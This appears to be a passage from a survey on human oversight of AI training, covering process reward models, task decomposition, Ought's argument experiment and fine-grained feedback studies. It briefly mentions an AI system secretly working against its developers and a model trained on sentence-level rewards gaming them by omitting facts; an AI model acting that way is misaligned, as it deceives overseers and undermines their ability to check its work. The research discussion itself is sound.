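Checking answers also has limits, since many tasks have no answer to check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defends DeepSeek's choice for mathematics and code but notes that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for subjective work such as creative writing. DeepSeek still used a learned reward model for preferences on more general tasks in R1's last training stage, according to a later version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Later in 2025, DeepSeek used a learned proof verifier to train DeepSeekMath-V2 to write proofs.

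### Agents and proofs in late 2026

For agents, some step-level feedback now comes from ordinary programs. Bhat (2026), of the company CoreThink AI, noted in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct. Bhat's alternative is to build the agent from small components and check each one's output against a written specification. For example, a program can check that a tool exists and that the agent's inputs to it have the right form.

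On programming and customer-service tests, models using this method scored an average of 27.8 points higher than models trained by reinforcement learning on a similar budget. The programs can't catch every error, though. Suppose a customer asks to change a flight and the agent cancels it. The cancellation tool exists and the booking number is valid, so the action passes both checks. Catching this error requires comparing the action with what the customer wanted. Bhat leaves such judgments to small trained models and tests their reliability instead of proving it.

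In proof grading, the human labels from 2023, PRM800K, are still useful for some tasks but not others. *LeanPRM* compares two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model, one trained on PRM800K and the other on Lean-based labels, with the same number of updates. Both write out their reasoning before they judge a proof. On ProcessBench, the copy trained on human labels scored 83.0 and the copy trained on Lean-based labels scored 74.9. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 84.9 without special training.

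The order reversed on IMO-GradingBench, which contains olympiad proofs graded by people. The copy trained on Lean-based labels scored 66.4 and the one trained on PRM800K scored 57.0, while guessing would score 50. The PRM800K copy accepted about 79% of the proofs, although only 30% were correct. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the labels and how much from practice on proofs, which PRM800K doesn't provide. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.4 without special training, so a developer with access to a leading general-purpose model may not need a separate PRM to grade proofs.

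*LeanPRM* also compares eight step-labeling methods published from 2023 to 2026, of which only PRM800K used human raters. The list covers only published research, so large developers may still collect human step labels privately.

### Who checks the substitutes?

People still label many of the tests that researchers use to evaluate these methods. They also supply the answers, theorems or rules that most of the training labels are based on.

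| Source of training labels | What people still supply | Human-labeled tests |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Wang, Li and colleagues | Answer keys | 160 steps labeled by the researchers |
| Continuations and a judge, Qwen team | Answer keys and the judge's instructions | ProcessBench |
| Reweighted continuations, Ding and colleagues | Answer keys | ProcessBench |
| Corrected continuations, *Noise-aware Learning* | Answer keys and the judge's instructions | PRM800K test labels, ProcessBench |
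| A model's own probabilities, Gadetsky and colleagues | The instructions for scoring | ProcessBench |
| Z3 and Isabelle, Kamoi and colleagues | Problems and formal rules | ProcessBench |
| Lean and a model, *LeanPRM* | Theorems and formal rules | ProcessBench, Hard2Verify, IMO-GradingBench |

A test needs far fewer labels than a training set, but each label matters more because researchers use the test to decide which training method works. Six of the seven methods in the table rely on ProcessBench, which leaves out the solutions its experts disagreed about most.

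People also have to decide what counts as an error, including whether to reject a true step that lacks a justification. A program can then apply that standard, strict or lenient, to millions of steps.

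## Were the pieces really small, easy and self-contained?

Raters in the three projects made small judgments, but they all had information beyond the piece they were judging, whether summaries of earlier passages, the preceding steps or the right answer.

| | OpenAI's books (2021) | DeepMind's word problems (2022) | OpenAI's competition problems (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece judged | A summary of about 450 words of a book, or of a series of summaries | Each step up to the first major mistake | Each step up to the first bad one |
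| Surrounding context | Summaries of what came before; on the opening pages, also the rater's memory of the text | The problem and the rest of the solution | The problem and all earlier steps |
| Outside help | None for passages; higher up, model-written summaries replaced the text | A reference solution | The correct final answer |
| Who cut up the task | A program | The model, by its line breaks | The model, by its line breaks |
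| Standard of correctness | OpenAI's guidelines, applied to the text or to the model's summaries | The reference solution and DeepMind's definition of a major mistake | The answer key, OpenAI's instructions and the rater's own mathematics |

A rater had to follow the first eight steps of a solution to judge the ninth. In the problem about two bags of colored balls, the step with the miscount looks fine to anyone who has forgotten an earlier line.

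The book raters came closer to judging self-contained pieces, but on the opening pages they remembered text that the model had only in summary. Context also caused a problem in training. Raters usually compared two candidate summaries given the same summaries of earlier passages, but for some time the reward model received different earlier summaries with each candidate, so it had to predict the rater's verdict from material the rater hadn't seen.

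Wu and colleagues also concluded that the passages should have been shorter. Their reward model worked less well on the book passages than an earlier one had on Reddit posts, and they thought shorter passages might have shown sooner that the method could work. But halving the passages would double the number of leaf tasks to about 400 per book, and each rater would see even less of the story.

The raters who labeled math solutions had the most help, but nobody can give them a reference solution or final answer for an unsolved problem. They would have to check each step without knowing whether the solution contained a mistake. It is hard to say how much worse they would do, because neither Uesato and colleagues nor Lightman and colleagues reported having people label the same solutions with and without this help.

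Outside mathematics, a small question can be as hard as a large one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives an example from AI safety research. Researchers who want to know whether a new AI system is secretly working against its developers might have to judge the relevance of an experiment on another model that was built to misbehave. This is only one part of the assessment, but experts may well disagree about it, and a wrong judgment could invalidate the whole assessment. The paper points out that current proposals for scalable oversight assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. It still considers decomposition useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, even if it isn't easy.

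### Ought's test with isolated steps

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) is the most direct test of isolated pieces, and it predates all three projects. It studied whether a group of people could tell true claims about a text from false ones when each person saw only one step of an argument. Wu and colleagues cited this experiment when they wrote that how far natural tasks can be decomposed was an open question.

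An Ought employee read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The employee had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the employee built an argument that the claim was true, using subclaims and short quotes. Another person who had read the review chose quotes that undermined the argument, but couldn't add any explanation.

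Some judges saw the main claim, its subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Others saw a single subclaim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 characters of rebuttal, and estimated how likely that subclaim was to be true. None of them saw the full review, which might have 5,000 characters.

At least four people judged each step. The researchers combined their estimates into one score per step and accepted the main claim only if every step scored above a threshold. They compared this with two simpler versions. Judges saw only the main claim in one, and the main claim with quotes but no subclaims in the other.

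| What a judge saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim only | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, and the argument with subclaims did well by that measure. But it also rejected more than half of the true claims, and rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The researchers also chose the settings for each version after seeing the data. For the version with subclaims, they used the lowest estimates for each step, so one skeptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. With two other settings, accuracy was 59% and 55%.

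The results don't show whether breaking the argument into smaller subclaims worked better than using quotes alone, and some judges of the version with subclaims had more text to read.

The researchers looked at false claims that judges had accepted under one of the less strict settings. In most cases, the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats." With only these quotes, the claim seems plausible. But the reviewer was describing immature adults, and the review mentioned that one of them was a college graduate. Several such remarks across the review ruled out high school, but no short quote did. As Ought described the pattern, a claim can be more than 60% likely given a quote but less than 10% likely given the whole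 text. The request for "her hand" in *Pride and Prejudice* has the same structure.

In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. However, the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history. Judges didn't notice the gap between the subclaims and the main claim, and the person writing the rebuttal couldn't point it out using only quotes.

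True claims failed when the evidence for them was spread across too much text. One review has a paragraph about the small humiliations of a woman named Ruth. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality, so an argument made of short quotes is unconvincing.

Ought concluded that people working on isolated steps could identify some bad arguments, but that the method was brittle because they disagreed so much about the same step. It suggested clearer instructions, rebuttals with explanations, and larger trees of arguments, and hoped the method would eventually work for whole collections of books. It also warned against generalizing from the results. The employees who made up the claims knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that suited this kind of argument. Some judges also worked on several steps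 of the same argument, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded judgments when people said seeing other steps had influenced them.

### Small verdicts on a whole text

Judging small units works better when raters can read the whole source. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. In one, annotators gave the whole summary a single rating. In the other, they marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the share of faithful clauses. Three people judged each of 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles.

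On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between annotators' scores for the story summaries was 18.5 with whole-summary ratings and 6.8 with clause labels. For the biomedical summaries, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in the same order, but the clause labels made that ranking more certain.

Some of this improvement comes from how the scores are calculated. Two annotators who each reject two of a summary's 20 clauses both give it 90 points, even if they rejected different clauses. The story comparison also used different annotators for the two methods, because the researchers took the whole-summary ratings from an earlier study. They collected both kinds of judgment themselves for the biomedical articles, where the improvement was smaller.

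Labeling only half of the clauses gave a similar ranking of the summaries, though with 30% to 40% more spread between annotators. A developer could therefore save labor by having people check a random sample of clauses. But this worked because errors were common in these summaries. A sample could easily miss the only error in an otherwise accurate summary.

Krishna and colleagues also tried to save annotators reading by highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. They planted errors in 50 clauses and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Annotators were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers had picked the sentences by hand. The highlights sped up work on the first few clauses, but annotators soon knew the text well enough not to need them. Nearly all annotators who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the whole document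 first. One reason was that the highlights sometimes left out a character's name. Annotators also had to search the rest of the text for anything that might support a clause before rejecting it.

The judgments in this study were small, but they required a lot of reading. The stories averaged about 5,200 words, which is manageable, but the book project was trying to avoid having raters read whole novels. Krishna and colleagues also tested only faithfulness and cautioned that their findings might not apply to coherence or to whether a summary includes the important points.

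### Training on sentence-level labels

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested whether small judgments also train better models. Their model answered questions using passages from Wikipedia. Raters marked parts of sentences that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and sentences that the passages didn't support. They also judged whether the answer as a whole was missing information. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each kind of label and combined the three scores during reinforcement learning.

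For comparison, the same group of raters chose the better answer in each of six pairs, as in ordinary preference training. This took about six minutes per question, as did the detailed labeling.

Raters agreed on 83% of the parts of sentences, on 92% of the sentences when checking facts, and on 85% of the answers when judging completeness. The researchers reported that agreement was higher than for the paired comparisons. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they may overstate agreement, as DeepMind's figures did. The labels were also easier to learn from. The reward model for completeness predicted which of two answers was more complete 71% of the time, while the one trained on overall preferences predicted the preferred answer 57% of the time.

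The model trained on detailed labels made fewer errors of both kinds than the one trained on preferences, and its answers were more often complete. Its advantage was much smaller when raters compared the overall quality of the two models' answers to 200 questions. They preferred its answers on 61 questions (30.5%) and the other model's on 49 (24.5%), and rated the remaining 90 (45%) as ties. The difference between 61 and 49 could easily be due to chance.

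The judgment of the whole answer proved essential. Raters found information missing from 75% of the answers they labeled. When Wu, Hu and colleagues left out the reward model for completeness, the trained model gave short, accurate answers that omitted relevant facts. A model trained only to avoid bad sentences can do well by writing fewer sentences. When they left out the reward model for relevance instead, answers became about three quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the passages.

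These raters also saw more than a single sentence. They had the relevant passages and a human-written answer. The researchers provided that answer to make their comparison with other training methods fair, and said the labeling shouldn't normally require it.

### When a verdict needs more context

Research on translation shows more directly what raters miss without context. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators compared human and machine translations. They had no statistically significant preference when they judged isolated sentences for accuracy, but they preferred the human translations when they judged entire documents.

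*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) gives an example from a machine translation of a Chinese news article about a cultural festival. The festival has one name in the first sentence and another, "2016 Python Cultural Festival", in the second. Someone who reads both sentences can see that something is wrong, but someone who reads only the second, without the Chinese original, has little reason to object, since a festival could have that name.

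A judgment can also be divided by criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers evaluate work on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 had written three responses to each task, with prompts designed to produce different levels of quality. The lawyers either scored one response against a detailed checklist or chose the better of two.

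The whole-document comparisons matched the intended order much more closely than the checklist scores did. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.91, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, while the checklist's was 0.15. A single comparison favored the intended version 67% of the time, and the checklist did so 54% of the time. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

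This doesn't prove that dividing the judgment caused the problem. People often find it easier to compare two things than to score one, whether they are judging a whole or a part. Length may also explain some of the gap, since lawyers could have favored longer documents when they saw two side by side. Yang and colleagues also tested only one set of checklists. But legal experts wrote those checklists for these very tasks, so the result is a reason not to assume that a list of small criteria adds up to an expert's view of the whole.

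People also disagree about single factual claims:

- In *VeriTrail* (2025), five annotators checked claims against nine or ten articles each. Their agreement was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.
- In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators saw each claim with the neighboring sentences and up to ten search results. They agreed on 78% to 84% of the claims, depending on the set of labels, with a kappa of 0.50 to 0.64.

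These figures are only a little higher than a figure for whole documents. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts who compared pairs of research reports agreed 71% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43. The tasks are too different for this comparison to show whether smaller units improve agreement.

Agreement can be much higher once somebody has found the evidence. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators read a model's full answer and looked for evidence about each claim, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. Two other people then relabeled 50 of the claims, using the passage the original judgment was based on. All three labels matched for 94% of these claims. But any mistake in choosing the passage would have affected the new labels too. In Ought's experiment, judges who saw only the quotes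 about "kids" and "brats" could have agreed with one another and still been wrong about the film.

The evidence for finer pieces is therefore mostly about how much text a rater judges at once. Clause and sentence labels give steadier scores and show a model where its errors are. The evidence for context is about how much a rater reads before judging. These findings are compatible. In both *LongEval* and the sentence-level training experiment, raters judged short pieces of text with the relevant source in front of them. The book project reduced both how much raters judged and how much they read, and most of its savings came from the reduced reading.

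### Going back to the text, and learning where to cut

Wu and colleagues' reply to much of this was that their procedure was a simple first version. They would have preferred to let raters check higher-level summaries against the book, so that the reward at the top of the tree measured what people want, a good summary of the book. They found this especially promising if the helper model could also answer questions. A rater who came across a surprising marriage proposal in a summary could then ask the model where it happened and read that page.

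A model could also learn how to divide the task. In Wu and colleagues' general scheme, the model chooses whether to answer directly or get help. To get help, it generates one question at a time, so each question can depend on the previous answer, which isn't possible with a fixed procedure. For example, if one answer identifies an unfamiliar character as Anna's brother, the next question could be what happened between him and Anna.

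The commenter who had spoken for the project on the Alignment Forum accepted that the simple version would produce worse summaries than training on whole books, and that many problems don't divide cleanly. But when a task becomes too large for people to judge, the alternative may be to reward results. For example, people would reward a plan for leading to a high score because they could no longer judge whether the plan was good before it was carried out. Dividing the task imperfectly could still be better than that.

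Access to the text helps only if raters know when to use it. A false report of a marriage proposal in a summary of a Jane Austen novel wouldn't look suspicious, and if the summary omits a theme, raters have no claim to look up. Raters who check everything have to read the whole book. How much access helps therefore depends on whether helper models can direct raters to the right passages, including ones the summary leaves out.

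*Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) later tried parts of this with people. Instead of using fixed rules, like those that divided the books, it trained a model to divide programs based on how much each division helped people repair the code, measured by whether they succeeded and how quickly. This is close to what Wu and colleagues had in mind, but programmers can test repaired code by running it, and there is no such test for a book summary.

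Other experiments gave people help without dividing the task. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people criticized a model's answers and its criticisms of answers. On mathematics questions from China's college entrance exam, one small model's answers were 46% accurate, and people who criticized them reached 53%. People who criticized the model's criticisms reached 56%, about nine percentage points higher than the criticisms themselves. On an English exam, criticizing the model's criticisms also took less time than answering the questions, 15 minutes compared with 22. But each level gave people more material to consider, so the experiment supports helping raters but not giving them smaller pieces.

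*Confirmation bias* (2025) tested several ways of helping people judge a model's answers on subjects they were unlikely to know better than the model did. In two studies, none of these methods did better overall than letting people consult the model.

Nobody appears to have repeated the book project with raters who could return to the text and question a model about it. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), it was still an open question which tasks can be usefully decomposed and how to do so without losing the purpose of oversight.
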